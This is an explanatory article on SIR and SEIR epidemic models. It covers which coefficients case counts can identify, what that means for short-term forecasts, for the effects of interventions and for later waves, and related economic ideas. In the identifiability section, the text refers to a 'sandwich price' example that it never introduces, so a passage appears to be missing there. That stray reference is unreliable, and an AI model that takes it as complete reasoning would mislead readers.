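# Forecasting infection waves for policy with epidemic models whose coefficients are not identified

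## Compartmental models and the dispute over their coefficients

A compartmental model of an epidemic divides a population into groups, such as people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who can no longer pass it on, and describes the flows between them with equations. Epidemiologists have used these models for about a century, on diseases from plague and influenza to Ebola and COVID-19. A few coefficients, often called parameters, set the speed or size of each flow. To forecast a wave (a rise in infections followed by a fall), modellers usually take some coefficients from earlier research, adjust the rest until the model's curve matches the case counts so far, and then run the equations forward.

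Quite different sets of coefficients in a compartmental model can match the same case counts about equally well and still produce different forecasts. Researchers nevertheless fitted these models to COVID-19 curves in dozens of countries, and governments in India, the UK and the US took advice based on such models. Modellers and philosophers of science still disagree about when to trust a forecast from a model whose coefficients the data cannot determine.

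### The SIR model

The best-known compartmental model has three groups and takes its name, SIR, from them: susceptible, infected and removed. Removed people have either recovered with immunity or died. Let S, I and R stand for the share of the population in each group, so that S + I + R = 1. Three equations give the rate at which each share changes:

dS/dt = −β × S × I

dI/dt = β × S × I − γ × I

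dR/dt = γ × I

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, published compartmental models as the simplest case of a broader theory in which a patient's chances of infecting others and of recovering change from day to day during the illness.

The transmission rate, β, is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Later in an epidemic, many of the people an infected person meets are immune, so the actual number is β × S, and multiplying by I gives the total new infections per day. This assumes that everyone mixes evenly with everyone else. The removal rate, γ, is the share of infected people who stop being infectious each day. If γ is 0.07, people stay infectious for 1/0.07 days on average, or about two weeks.

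Nobody observes S, I and R directly. Health authorities publish case counts, and two numbers connect those counts to the equations. Population size, N, converts shares into numbers of people. If S falls from 0.900 to 0.899 in a day in a city of 10 million, then 10,000 people were infected that day. The reporting fraction, ε, is the share of infections that appear in the official count. If ε is one in ten, the city reports 1,000 cases. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) treats hospital admissions and deaths in the same way, each with its own fraction and delay after infection.

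### Why a wave rises, peaks and falls

The reproduction number is the average number of people one case infects. At the start of an epidemic, when everyone is susceptible, it is written R0 and equals β/γ, the infections one case causes per day times the days an infection lasts. At a later time t it is Rt = R0 × S, because only contacts with susceptible people can produce new cases. Neither R0 nor Rt is related to the removed share R.

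Melikechi and colleagues use β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, which make R0 equal to 3, as a rough match for New York City before its lockdown of March 2020. In the first weeks of such an epidemic, every 1,000 infected people infect 210 others a day while 70 recover or die. The number infected therefore grows by 14 percent a day, the early growth rate β − γ, and doubles about every five days. When half the population is still susceptible, every 1,000 infected people infect only 105 others a day, and growth slows to 3.5 percent. When the susceptible share reaches one third, new infections equal removals at 70 a day and the number infected peaks. At a susceptible share of one fifth, there are 42 new infections a day for every 70 removals, and the number infected falls by almost 3 percent a day.

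The same reasoning works for any values. Infections stop growing when β × S equals γ, that is, when S has fallen to 1/R0. In Kermack and McKendrick's equations, an epidemic can end even if susceptible people remain and the germ has not grown weaker, which they presented as a correction to two common explanations of why epidemics end. Infections start to decline while many people can still catch the disease, and some of them never do. With R0 at 3, the formula for the final size of an epidemic leaves about 6 percent of the population uninfected.

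### What starts another wave

With constant coefficients, these equations produce only one wave. S can only fall, so once Rt drops below 1 it stays there. *Sensitivity to model structure*, a comparison of compartmental models, attributes this to the SIR model's assumptions that no one enters or leaves the population, that mixing is even, and that one infection gives permanent immunity. A second wave means that one of these assumptions has failed or that a coefficient has changed.

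*SUTRA* (Agrawal, Kanitkar and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind a model that Indian government advisers used, describes how infections can rise again after a wave has peaked. People may drop their masks and meet more often, or a more infectious variant may displace the old one; either raises β. Suppose a wave has just passed its peak with S at 0.30, so that Rt is 0.9. If β then doubles from 0.21 to 0.42, for either reason, Rt jumps to 1.8 and infections climb again. Immunity may also fade. If S rises from 0.30 to 0.50 because recovered people can catch the disease again, Rt becomes 1.5 with β still at 0.21.

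Infection may also spread to people it had not previously reached. Agrawal and colleagues define an epidemic's reach, ρ, as the share of the population it can currently get to. An epidemic confined to 3 million people in a country of 10 million has a reach of 0.3, and with R0 at 3 it peaks when about 1 million of those 3 million remain susceptible. The other 7 million remain as susceptible as before. Some of them may live in the same places as the 3 million but have isolated themselves completely.

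Kermack and McKendrick calculated that in a population at the threshold, where Rt is 1, a 5 percent rise in infectivity would cause an epidemic that infects roughly 10 percent of people. They thought this might help explain large epidemics that seemed to have very little cause. A change in testing, however, changes the published curve without changing infections, because it affects only the reporting fraction.

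### Identifiability

A coefficient is identified when the model and the data together fix it to one value. Case counts alone do not identify the reporting rate, since 1,000 reported cases may be one in ten of 10,000 infections or one in five of 5,000. The counts fix only the product of the reporting rate and the number of infections. A product or other combination that data can fix, even when its parts cannot be separated, is a composite coefficient.

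A coefficient is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine it. The sandwich price fails this test, because even a hundred days of exact takings would not determine it. A coefficient is practically identifiable if the noisy, incomplete data available determine it closely enough to be useful. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) gives one formal criterion, a finite confidence interval for the estimate, and ties the result to the length and quality of the data. This criterion is weak, because a finite interval can still be far too wide to act on.

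A taxi fare shows how a coefficient can be structurally but not practically identifiable. If four miles cost exactly £14 and five miles exactly £16, the rate is £2 a mile and the fixed charge is £6. If the driver rounded both fares to the nearest pound, the rate could be from about £1 to £3 a mile, and the fixed charge from about £1.50 to £10.50.

β and γ have a similar problem, although exact daily infection counts and known starting conditions would determine both. Melikechi and colleagues simulated 1,000 noisy versions of their epidemic in a population of 10 million and fitted the SIR model to each, using data up to about the peak. The errors in β and γ were nearly equal in each fit, so β − γ, and therefore most of the rising curve, barely changed. But estimates of their ratio, R0 = β/γ, ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, when the true value was 3. The noise, which they chose for illustration,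 was severe. Its typical error of about 32,000 cases a day exceeded the true daily count for the first 80 days. They also note that earlier studies found much the same problem with noise constructed differently.

### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast describes what modellers expect to happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen under certain assumptions, for instance if schools stayed closed until summer. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) calls forecasts unconditional and projections conditional, but adds that every forecast also makes assumptions about behaviour and policy. Forecasters try to include their uncertainty about these assumptions in the forecast, while scenario modellers set the assumptions out separately and usually don't assign them probabilities. If someone does assign probabilities, and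 the scenarios cover the main uncertainties, a weighted combination of the projections becomes a forecast.

Modellers use the terms "projection", "scenario" and "forecast" in different ways. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, records how Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London explained the terms used around SPI-M-O, the modelling group that reports to the UK government's scientific advisers. In that usage, a projection extends the current situation with the coefficients held constant, and a scenario changes them by assumption. Running a fitted SIR model forward therefore gives a projection. It becomes a forecast only if someone also claims that the coefficients will stay constant, and nothing in the fit supports that claim. This is one reason forecasters usually keep to short horizons. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*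 identifies human behaviour and new variants as drivers that become highly uncertain over longer horizons.

Forecasts and projections also have to be checked differently. A forecast can be scored against the outcome, but a projection is harder to compare with it because people may act on the projection. In early 2020, Imperial College projected millions of deaths without social distancing. The US and UK governments then took major action, and *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* observes that the epidemic diverged from the worst case. This mismatch does not show that the projection was wrong. But Northcott (2022), in *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, objects to exempting projections from testing altogether. An untestable model gets no feedback, and a projection can be compared with the outcome where actual policy came close to one of its scenarios.

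### The dispute

The problem of a good fit with a doubtful explanation is as old as the SIR model. Kermack and McKendrick fitted a curve to the weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906, and it roughly followed their rise and fall. They warned readers not to deduce the values of the constants from it, since none of their assumptions about rats and fleas strictly held. Bacaër (2012), in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, found that fitting the model with constant coefficients gives them quite unrealistic values. Plague also returned to Bombay seasonally every year from 1897 until at least 1911. The 1906 wave ended because of the season rather than a shortage of susceptible people, so the model matched the decline but gave no reason to expect plague to return the next year.

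One side of the modern argument holds that a fitted curve can forecast well enough without separate values for each coefficient. A hospital manager who needs next week's patient numbers does not need the individual factors if those numbers depend only on composite coefficients that the data determine. *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology* (2026) states the general principle that good prediction does not require a mechanistic model with interpretable coefficients, provided that the predictions hold up on data not used in the fitting. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), otherwise a warning about extrapolating growth curves, grants that some models with many unidentified coefficients fit well because a few combinations control their behaviour, though forecasters still need enough data to estimate those combinations. Agrawal and colleagues add a practical objection to more realistic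 models, which have too many coefficients for reported data to determine reliably. Their own model needs two composites, which they use to forecast for as long as the values hold and re-estimate when the curve departs from the equations.

The other side replies that matching a curve is weak evidence that people move between the groups as the equations require, and that without a tested mechanism nobody knows how the model will perform in new conditions. Some early COVID-19 fits had plainly wrong coefficients. *Single Parameter Estimation Approach for Robust Estimation of SIR Model* reports that fits for Brazil, Turkey and Iran in April 2020 implied infectious periods of 0.7 to 1.5 days. Northcott goes further, arguing that causal relations in epidemics are unstable, so a model's success in one place or month gives little reason to trust it in another. When cases in India rose again in 2021,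 the modeller Gautam Menon wrote that coefficients would have to change by unrealistic amounts to account for the rise, and that "the conservative assumption of continuity from the past must be abandoned". Agrawal, in The Wire's *Official COVID projections were toppled by virus variants*, accepts that the predictions hold only if the "phase" of the epidemic does not change. The two sides still dispute how useful a forecast with that condition is to a government, given that a new wave usually begins with a change of phase.

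## Which coefficients reported cases can determine

Case counts from the first weeks of an epidemic determine very few of a model's coefficients. Counts from a whole wave determine more, but even with perfect counts, some coefficients can be determined only with outside evidence.

### Early growth

In the first weeks almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and drops out of the SIR equation for the infected share:

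dI/dt = β × I − γ × I = (β − γ) × I

A quantity whose daily change is a fixed multiple of itself grows exponentially:

I(t) = I(0) × exp((β − γ) × t)

Reported cases per day equal β × I(t) × N × ε, so they grow at the same rate as I(t). On a logarithmic scale they form a straight line, which has only a slope and a height. The slope is the growth rate, r = β − γ, and the height depends on the product of β, ε, N and I(0). More accurate counting can't separate β from γ while the line stays straight.

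In the New York example, β was 0.21, γ was 0.07 and R0 was 3. With β at 0.28 and γ at 0.14, cases grow by the same 14 percent a day, but R0 is 2. If nothing else changes, 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and 15 percent at the peak of the second.

The line bends once the susceptible share starts to fall, and it bends faster when β is larger. The difference is small at first. When a tenth of the population has been infected, growth has slowed to 11.9 percent a day with the first pair of values and 11.2 percent with the second. Ordinary noise in daily counts easily hides a gap this small, which helps explain why Melikechi and colleagues' estimates of R0 ranged so widely.

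### R0 and the timing of infection

For many diseases people are not infectious as soon as they catch the infection. The SEIR model adds a compartment, E, for people who are infected but not yet infectious. They leave it at a rate σ, so the average latent period is 1/σ days:

dE/dt = β × S × I − σ × E

dI/dt = σ × E − γ × I

The latent period delays infections without adding any, so R0 is still β/γ. Early on, S is close to 1 and both E and I grow at the same rate r. Replacing dE/dt with r × E and dI/dt with r × I gives

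(r + σ) × E = β × I

(r + γ) × I = σ × E

Multiplying these two lines together and cancelling E × I leaves (r + σ)(r + γ) = β × σ. Dividing both sides by σ × γ gives

R0 = (1 + r/σ) × (1 + r/γ)

Case counts determine the growth rate r, but calculating R0 also requires the latent and infectious periods, which have to come from other sources. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 14 percent a day. If the latent period is 2 days and people are then infectious for 4, R0 is 2.0. Periods of 3 and 7 days make it 2.8, and periods of 5 and 10 days make it 4.1. Infections start to fall when half the population is immune if R0 is 2.0, but only when about three quarters are immune if it is 4.1.

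For a given total length of the exposed and infectious stages, R0 also depends on how the time is divided between them. *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves in the Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered (SEIR) model* points out that omitting the small cross term, r² times the product of the two periods, is the same as using an SIR model in which people are infectious for both periods. For periods of 3 and 7 days, this lowers the estimated R0 from 2.8 to 2.4.

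The formula is a special case of a general relation between the growth rate and the generation time, which is the time from one person's infection to the infections they cause. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* notes that a modeller can estimate the growth rate from case counts without assuming a mechanism, but needs the distribution of generation times to convert it to a reproduction number. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* shows that the conversion also depends on who meets whom in populations whose groups mix differently.

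Even with good evidence on timing, reported cases don't always determine the transmission coefficients. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) uses a latent period of 11 days, an infectious period of 6 days and a growth rate of 1/21 a day, which give an R0 of 1.95 in the SEIR model. But people can also catch Ebola from the bodies of the dead. Once the model includes that route, many combinations of transmission from the living and from the dead produce the same early growth. Separating the two routes requires evidence about how people caught the disease.

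### The reporting fraction and the population

The reporting fraction raises a different problem, which a longer series of counts does not solve. Let P be the effective population, the number of people the epidemic can reach, and let S and I now stand for numbers of people instead of shares. The SIR equations become

dS/dt = −β × S × I / P

dI/dt = β × S × I / P − γ × I

Now multiply every compartment by ε. Write s for ε × S, i for ε × I and p for ε × P. Because ε × (S × I / P) equals (ε × S) × (ε × I) / (ε × P), the equations keep exactly the same form:

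ds/dt = −β × s × i / p

di/dt = β × s × i / p − γ × i

Reported cases per day are β × s × i / p. The reporting fraction ε and the population P appear in these equations only as their product p. An epidemic in a population of 10 million with one in ten infections reported has the same reported curve as an epidemic in a population of 2 million with half of infections reported. With an R0 of 3, both end with about 940,000 reported cases, but 9.4 million people have been infected in the first and 1.9 million in the second.

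The argument assumes that ε stays constant. When ε changes, the growth rate of reported cases is the sum of the growth rates of ε and of infections. If infections are level while new testing sites double ε over two weeks, reported cases rise by 5 percent a day.

### What a whole wave and outside evidence add

As a wave progresses, the growth rate of i falls in step with the cumulative number of reported cases, C:

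growth rate = (β − γ) − β × C / p

Early in a wave, C/p is close to zero and reported cases reveal only β − γ. As growth slows, they also reveal β/p. The shape of the wave around and after its peak then makes it possible to separate β, γ and p. By the day the number infected peaks, 71 percent of the wave's infections have occurred if R0 is 3, and 63 percent if R0 is 2. Perfect data from a complete wave would identify β, γ and p, provided that everyone within the epidemic's reach was susceptible at the start.

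If that condition fails, the data can determine fewer coefficients separately. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (2025) analyses an SIR model in which the modeller observes only an unknown multiple, k, of the infected share and doesn't know the initial susceptible share, S(0). The data then determine γ and three combinations: β/k, β × S(0) and k × I(0). A transmission rate of 0.21 in a fully susceptible population gives the same curve as 0.42 in a population that is already half immune, if k is also twice as high. For a new virus, a modeller may reasonably set S(0) to 1, which gives β and then k. Before a later wave, estimating S(0) requires further evidence.

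Knowing the size of the population at risk helps because it lets a modeller convert counts of infections into shares of that population. Kiss and Simon (2022), in *On parameter identifiability in network-based epidemic models*, show that the early growth rate and the share of the population infected by the end together determine β and γ in the SIR model. If z is that final share, R0 equals −ln(1 − z)/z. If z is 0.94 and the early growth rate, β − γ, is 0.14, then R0 is 3, γ is 0.07 and β is 0.21. But z includes unreported infections, so a health authority that knows only its reported total can't calculate z without ε.

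A seroprevalence survey can supply ε. Suppose p is 1 million, the authority has reported 200,000 cases, and a blood survey estimates that 2 million people have been infected. Then ε is one in ten and the effective population is 10 million. Any error in the survey carries over to the effective population, so if the true number infected could be from 1.6 to 2.4 million, the effective population could be from 8 to 12 million. The survey sample also has to represent the population in question.

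### How often published COVID-19 models pass the test

Models applied to COVID-19 were usually more complicated than SIR. Massonis, Banga and Villaverde (2020), in *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 36 model structures from 29 articles, 17 SIR-type and 19 SEIR-type. They produced 255 versions by varying which quantities a health authority measures and which coefficients change over time. For each version, they checked algebraically whether perfect data would determine each coefficient and the size of each compartment.

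| Quantity | Recovered in SIR-type versions (of 98) | Recovered in SEIR-type versions (of 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, β | 59 | 101 |
| Removal rate, γ | 51 | 111 |
| Latent period | not in these models | 145 |
| Number still susceptible | 65 | 103 |

In roughly a third of the versions, even perfect data would leave β, γ or the number of people still susceptible undetermined. The latent period could be determined much more often, but the number of removed people almost never could unless the authority measured it directly.

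These proportions are taken over a list of versions in which one model with many possible measurements appears many times, so they don't give the chance that a typical COVID-19 model was sound. The test is also lenient. It requires only that no nearby value fits the data equally well, so a coefficient can pass even if a distant value fits just as well.

The results for the simplest models match the scaling argument. In the basic SIR model, the data determine both β and γ if the authority counts every infected person, but only γ if it counts an unknown fraction. In the basic SEIR model with an unknown fraction of new cases counted, the data determine γ and the latent period but not β.

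Surprisingly, letting a coefficient vary over time sometimes made a model easier to determine. In one SIR-type model, people leave the infected group by two routes with separate rates. If both rates are constant, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the data unchanged. If only one rate varies over time, the constant rate can no longer compensate for changes in the other. This result applies to perfect data, where every small movement in the curve is informative. With noisy counts, a rate that is free to vary can also fit the noise.

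Massonis and colleagues also tried to repair a model with 16 coefficients. Measurements of the people in quarantine and isolation determined only five of them and left the number of susceptible people unknown. Also counting infected people with symptoms determined six more coefficients and the number susceptible. Removing the compartment for people without symptoms, or replacing six separate death rates with two, also determined the number susceptible. Only the extra count adds new information, while the other repairs assume that people without symptoms can be ignored or that several death rates are equal. If the assumption is wrong, the model will produce a definite but wrong answer.

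### Types of data

Health authorities can count new infections per day (incidence) or estimate how many people are infected at one time (prevalence). Dankwa, Brouwer and Donnelly (2022), in *Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission*, tested 26 combinations of model and data, treating the population size as unknown. In the SIR model, incidence determined γ and the starting numbers of susceptible and infected people, but not β or the starting number of immune people. Prevalence, expressed as a share of the population, determined β and γ but none of the starting numbers. Incidence and prevalence together determined both coefficients and all the starting numbers.

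Dankwa and colleagues left open why combining incidence and prevalence data works so well, but a short calculation explains it for the SIR model. Suppose the incidence curve implies that 1,000 people were infected at the start, and the prevalence series puts the infected share at 0.01 percent. The population must then be 10 million. Subtracting the susceptible and infected leaves the number already immune, and β follows because incidence had already fixed β/N. Their analysis assumes that authorities report every infection. If authorities report only one in ten, the same calculation gives a population of 1 million, which is ε × N, where ε is the fraction of infections reported. Dividing that figure by the census population gives ε.

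Saucedo, Laubmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Practical Identifiability Methods for an SEIR Model*, generated 10,000 noisy data sets at each of several noise levels, up to 30 percent, and fitted the model to each. Incidence data gave the most accurate coefficients, followed by prevalence and then cumulative totals, which some authorities publish instead of daily figures. Daily data generally gave better results than weekly or monthly data, and data that covered the peak helped.

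Their ranking depends partly on how they added noise. A 10 percent error in a running total of 100,000 is 10,000 cases, which can exceed the new cases on any single day. Real cumulative totals are sums of daily reports, so their errors don't behave this way. Each fit also started from the true values, which modellers don't know in a real epidemic.

### Noisy and short series

The algebra shows which coefficients reported cases cannot determine, but the available counts may still determine the others poorly. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an index, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a confidence interval's upper end to its lower end. If the interval for γ runs from 0.05 to 0.5 per day, the index is 1, and the infectious period could be anything from 2 to 20 days. The index is more informative than a rule that the interval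 must be finite, because it measures how wide the interval is.

In simulations by Karami and colleagues, the index of uncertainty generally fell as the series grew longer and tended to rise with noise and the number of coefficients fitted at once. Coefficients tied to stages not observed directly stayed the most uncertain. Adding counts of infectious and recovered people to the SEIR model greatly improved the estimates of how fast people move between stages. Karami and colleagues warn that a narrow interval can still miss the true value. The index also treats each coefficient separately, so β and γ can both have high values on it even when their difference is almost certain.

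*Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* shows that estimates of σ can improve sharply when the data extend past the peak. In a simulated SEIR epidemic with 5 percent noise, one method estimated σ much better from a 30-day series, which included the peak, than from a 20-day series, which ended before it. Other methods improved more gradually. Two of them predicted the infected and exposed numbers well from the 20-day series, even though their estimates of σ were poor.

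Outside evidence on the disease can substitute for a longer series of counts. Deva, Shingi and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of Epidemiological Models*, studied a model that officials in a large Indian city used for planning. The model separated patients who would die from those who would recover. A high death rate with a long delay before death looked the same in the counts as a lower death rate with a shorter delay. When they fixed the latent period, the infectious period and the time to death in advance, the estimates of the other coefficients became more precise. They used simulated data and the true durations. Published durations contain errors, which would carry over into every other estimate.

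Reported cases can sometimes determine R0 even when they can't determine the individual coefficients that make it up. Roosa and Chowell (2019), in *Assessing parameter identifiability in compartmental dynamic models using a computational approach*, fitted simulated data from models of influenza, Ebola and Zika, and in most cases recovered R0 accurately although the intervals for individual coefficients were wide. R0 can't always be recovered, because exponential growth in cases is consistent with any R0 above 1 if the timing of infection is left free.

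### Reparametrisation

A modeller who can't separate some coefficients can reparametrise the model, rewriting the equations so that only combinations of them remain. The scaled SIR equations above, for example, have three unknown coefficients, β, γ and p, where the original equations had four. SUTRA is also based on such combinations.

For the SEIR model, Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) show in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* that perfect data on the number infected determine β/N, the sum σ + γ and the product σ × γ. If the sum is 0.4 and the product is 0.03, the two rates are 0.3 and 0.1, but the data don't determine which is which. People might become infectious after about 3 days and stay infectious for 10, or become infectious after 10 days and stay infectious for about 3.

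In one test of ordinary fitting, a computer fitted a noise-free epidemic from a million different starting guesses. The true values were 0.3 for σ and 0.1 for γ, but about 80 percent of the guesses ended at the reversed pair, 0.1 for σ and 0.3 for γ.

Knowing the population can expose the error, because the reversed version may require more susceptible people than exist. In a similar example in *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models*, the true epidemic started with 8,485 susceptible people in a population of 9,039, and the reversed version required about 28,283. This check fails if the reporting fraction is unknown, because assuming a higher fraction brings the required number back down. It also fails when the true latent period is longer than the infectious period, because the reversed version then requires fewer susceptible people than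 there really are.

Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen rewrite the equations using u, the number susceptible divided by γ, and v, the total number exposed and infected divided by γ. The only coefficients in the new equations are β/N and the sum and product of γ and the rate at which exposed people become infectious. When they fitted all the coefficients and starting values, just under 80 percent of attempts succeeded with the new equations, while attempts with the original equations rarely did. They used data without noise and left the effect of noise to later work.

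The rewritten model also gives the current reproduction number, because Rt is β/N times u. If β/N is 0.2 and u is 7, Rt is 1.4 regardless of which of the two rates is which or what fraction of cases is reported. R0 still cannot be determined, because calculating it requires the number of susceptible people itself.

The new quantities are harder to interpret. One can think of u as the number of susceptible people multiplied by the average infectious period, but no survey measures it. Larger models produce stranger combinations. For a model with nine coefficients fitted to deaths alone, *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* found that the data fixed only one, the rate at which people without symptoms recover. The rewritten model has seven coefficients. One of them is the transmission rate from people without symptoms times the rate at which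 exposed people join that group, divided by the product of the rates of falling ill, entering hospital and dying, and a doctor could not say whether a given value of it was plausible. There is also more than one way to choose the composites, and Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen leave open which set is best.

In the SIR model, β is the number of people an infected person meets each day multiplied by the chance of infecting each one, and case counts determine only that product. More detailed models do not necessarily separate the two factors. In a model that tracks pairs of connected people, Kiss and Simon found nearly identical curves for an average of about 2.5 contacts with a high chance of transmission and 8.5 contacts with a low one. A limit on gatherings reduces contacts, while masks reduce the chance of transmission at each contact. A fitted β can show that transmission has fallen, but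 not whether contacts or the chance of transmission changed.

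## Which forecasts need identified coefficients

Case counts determine a few composite coefficients. These are enough to forecast the next few weeks if conditions stay the same, but they are often not enough to predict the effect of a new measure. They provide very little information about the size of the next wave.

### The next few weeks

Two epidemics can grow at the same speed with different coefficients. In epidemic A, β is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, so people stay infectious for 5 days on average and R0 is 2. In epidemic B, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, so people stay infectious for 10 days on average and R0 is 3. The growth rate, β − γ, is 0.2 a day in both. If each has 1,000 new reported cases today, each will have about 4,100 a week from today, so a forecaster can predict next week's cases without knowing which epidemic is under way.

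As in the New York example, the two curves separate once the susceptible share starts to fall. The gap becomes large over several months, but even after a tenth of the population has caught the disease, forecasts for the following week would differ by only about 7 percent.

An error in the growth rate itself usually does more damage. If cases are really growing by 0.22 a day and the forecaster estimates 0.20, the true figure is 15 percent above the forecast after one week and 75 percent above it after four. Massonis and colleagues therefore consider statistical models without mechanisms suitable for forecasts of one or a few weeks, and use mechanistic models for longer forecasts and for predicting the effects of measures. Unidentified coefficients also begin to make forecasts less accurate over long horizons. Deva and colleagues found that their original model had larger long-range errors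 than the version whose timing coefficients they had fixed in advance.

The composites also support forecasts only of the quantity the authority counts, or of something that stays in a constant ratio to it. A hospital that has admitted one in 20 reported cases all month can forecast its admissions from the case curve. An employer who wants to know how many staff will be infected, reported or not, needs the reporting fraction. In simulations for *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, a little noise in the observed numbers could make predictions of unobserved numbers unreliable.

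### The effect of a measure

If the government now cuts everyone's contacts by 55 percent, β falls to 0.18 in epidemic A and to 0.135 in epidemic B, while γ stays the same. The number of infected people then shrinks at a rate of 0.02 per day in A but keeps growing at a rate of 0.035 per day in B. If 1,000 people were infected when the measure began, about 550 are infected thirty days later in A and about 2,860 in B. The government could not have told from the early case counts which outcome to expect.

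The algebra shows why. If a measure cuts contacts by a share c, then early in an epidemic

new growth rate = (1 − c) × β − γ = (β − γ) − c × β

The counts determine β − γ, but the effect of the measure is c × β, so estimating it requires β separately. To stop growth, the government has to cut contacts by half in A and by two thirds in B.

Forecasting the effect of other measures does not require separating β from γ. If the authority tests widely and isolates an extra tenth of infected people each day instead of cutting contacts, γ rises by 0.1 and the growth rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in both epidemics. A forecaster who knows only β − γ can predict the new rate.

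| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, β | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Removal rate, γ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| R0 | 2 | 3 |
| Daily growth with no measure | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Daily growth after a 55 percent cut in contacts | −0.02 | 0.035 |
| Daily growth with an extra tenth of infected people isolated each day | 0.10 | 0.10 |

More realistic models have the same problem. Dankwa and colleagues cite a dengue study by Kao and Eisenberg, who found two sets of coefficients that fitted the case data about equally well but predicted very different numbers of cases after an intervention. According to an analysis of the Wuhan outbreak cited by Massonis and colleagues, predictions varied so widely mainly because of non-identifiability. Massonis and colleagues warn that choosing measures with such models can lead to bad or even dangerous strategies.

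For epidemics A and B, the missing evidence is the infectious period. If studies of infected people show that they are infectious for about 5 days, γ is 0.2, and adding the growth rate gives a β of 0.4. The forecast of the measure's effect then depends on the accuracy of those studies. If the infectious period were 7 days, β would be 0.34, and the same cut in contacts would leave infections growing at a rate of about 0.01 a day.

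### The next wave

A complete wave of reported cases may not determine how many people are still susceptible. The scaled SIR equations gave two epidemics with the same reported curve. Either could explain the first wave in a city of 10 million, with an R0 of 2 in both cases. The widespread epidemic spreads through the whole population, and the city reports one infection in ten. The confined epidemic spreads among only 2 million people, and the city reports one in two. For the curves to match, the widespread epidemic has to start with five times as many infected people.

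Each curve ends at about 797,000 reported cases. In the widespread account, about 8.0 million people have caught the disease and 2.0 million remain susceptible. In the confined account, 1.6 million have caught it and 8.4 million remain susceptible, most of whom the virus never reached.

The prospects for another wave differ greatly between the two cases. If the epidemic was widespread and nothing else changes, Rt is 2 × 0.20, or about 0.4, and an outbreak dies away. Even a variant that doubled β would raise Rt only to about 0.8. If the epidemic was confined and the barrier then breaks down so that the whole city mixes evenly, Rt is 2 × 0.84, or about 1.7. A second wave would then infect another 5.7 million people and produce 2.9 million reported cases, more than 3.5 times as many as in the first wave.

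A blood survey could easily distinguish the two accounts, since about 80 percent of the city would have been infected in one and 16 percent in the other. But a forecast of the second wave would also need the date when the barrier ends, which a survey can't provide. The barrier might last a year or fail next week, for reasons that don't appear in the first wave's data.

In the interview *Professor Sunetra Gupta*, Gupta attributes her 2020 disagreement with the modellers at Imperial College London to their assumptions rather than their equations. She argued that nobody could be certain when the virus had arrived or what share of infected people it killed, but that the Imperial group and others were very confident the share was 1 percent. Deaths alone could not determine the fatality rate. If 10,000 people have died, a rate of 1 percent implies a million infections and a rate of 0.1 percent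 implies 10 million, so the two rates give very different estimates of how many people could still catch the disease.

### Marschak's maxim and the Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem earlier with taxes and interest rates. In 1953 Jacob Marschak argued that economists can sometimes predict a policy's effect using only the combinations of coefficients that matter to that policy, without estimating every coefficient in a full model of the economy. These combinations are often much easier to estimate. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this Marschak's maxim. His earlier *Econometric Causality* (2008) describes the econometric approach to causes in similar terms, as defining and identifying new causal coefficients to address specific policy problems.

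A brewer's sales records illustrate the maxim. If the price of beer has varied over the years, the brewer can predict the effect of a new beer tax from how sales responded to price, without knowing anything about drinkers' incomes or tastes. This assumes that drinkers react to a tax as they would to any other price rise. If the price has never changed, the brewer can't make this prediction from the records, however long they are.

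For epidemics, the maxim means that a forecast under a new policy needs only the combinations of coefficients that the policy leaves fixed or changes in a known way. Isolating an extra tenth of infected people a day lowers β − γ by a known amount, so β − γ is enough. Cutting contacts by 55 percent lowers β by a known proportion, so the forecaster needs β itself.

Forecasting the effect of repeating an earlier measure can require even less. Suppose a lockdown in epidemic A took the growth rate from 0.20 to −0.02. The forecaster can't tell whether the lockdown cut contacts by 55 percent with β at 0.4 or by 73 percent with β at 0.3. But if the government lifts the lockdown and later imposes it again, the growth rate should fall by 0.22 in either case, provided that people comply as before and the susceptible share has hardly changed. The forecast requires only the product c × β, which can be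 estimated from the first lockdown.

The second economic argument applies to that proviso about compliance. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their decisions to the new rules. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In an epidemic, β depends partly on what people choose to do, which may change before a measure takes effect or in response to it.

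Suppose that people in epidemic A had already cut their contacts by 30 percent out of fear, and the modeller's inferred β of 0.4 reflects this. The government then orders limits that bring contacts to 55 percent below normal. The order cuts the remaining contacts by only 36 percent, which lowers β to 0.26, and infections keep growing at a rate of almost 0.06 a day. A modeller who applied the full 55 percent to the current β would have forecast a decline. That forecast fails even though β is correctly identified, because the modeller has the wrong value for the change in contacts.

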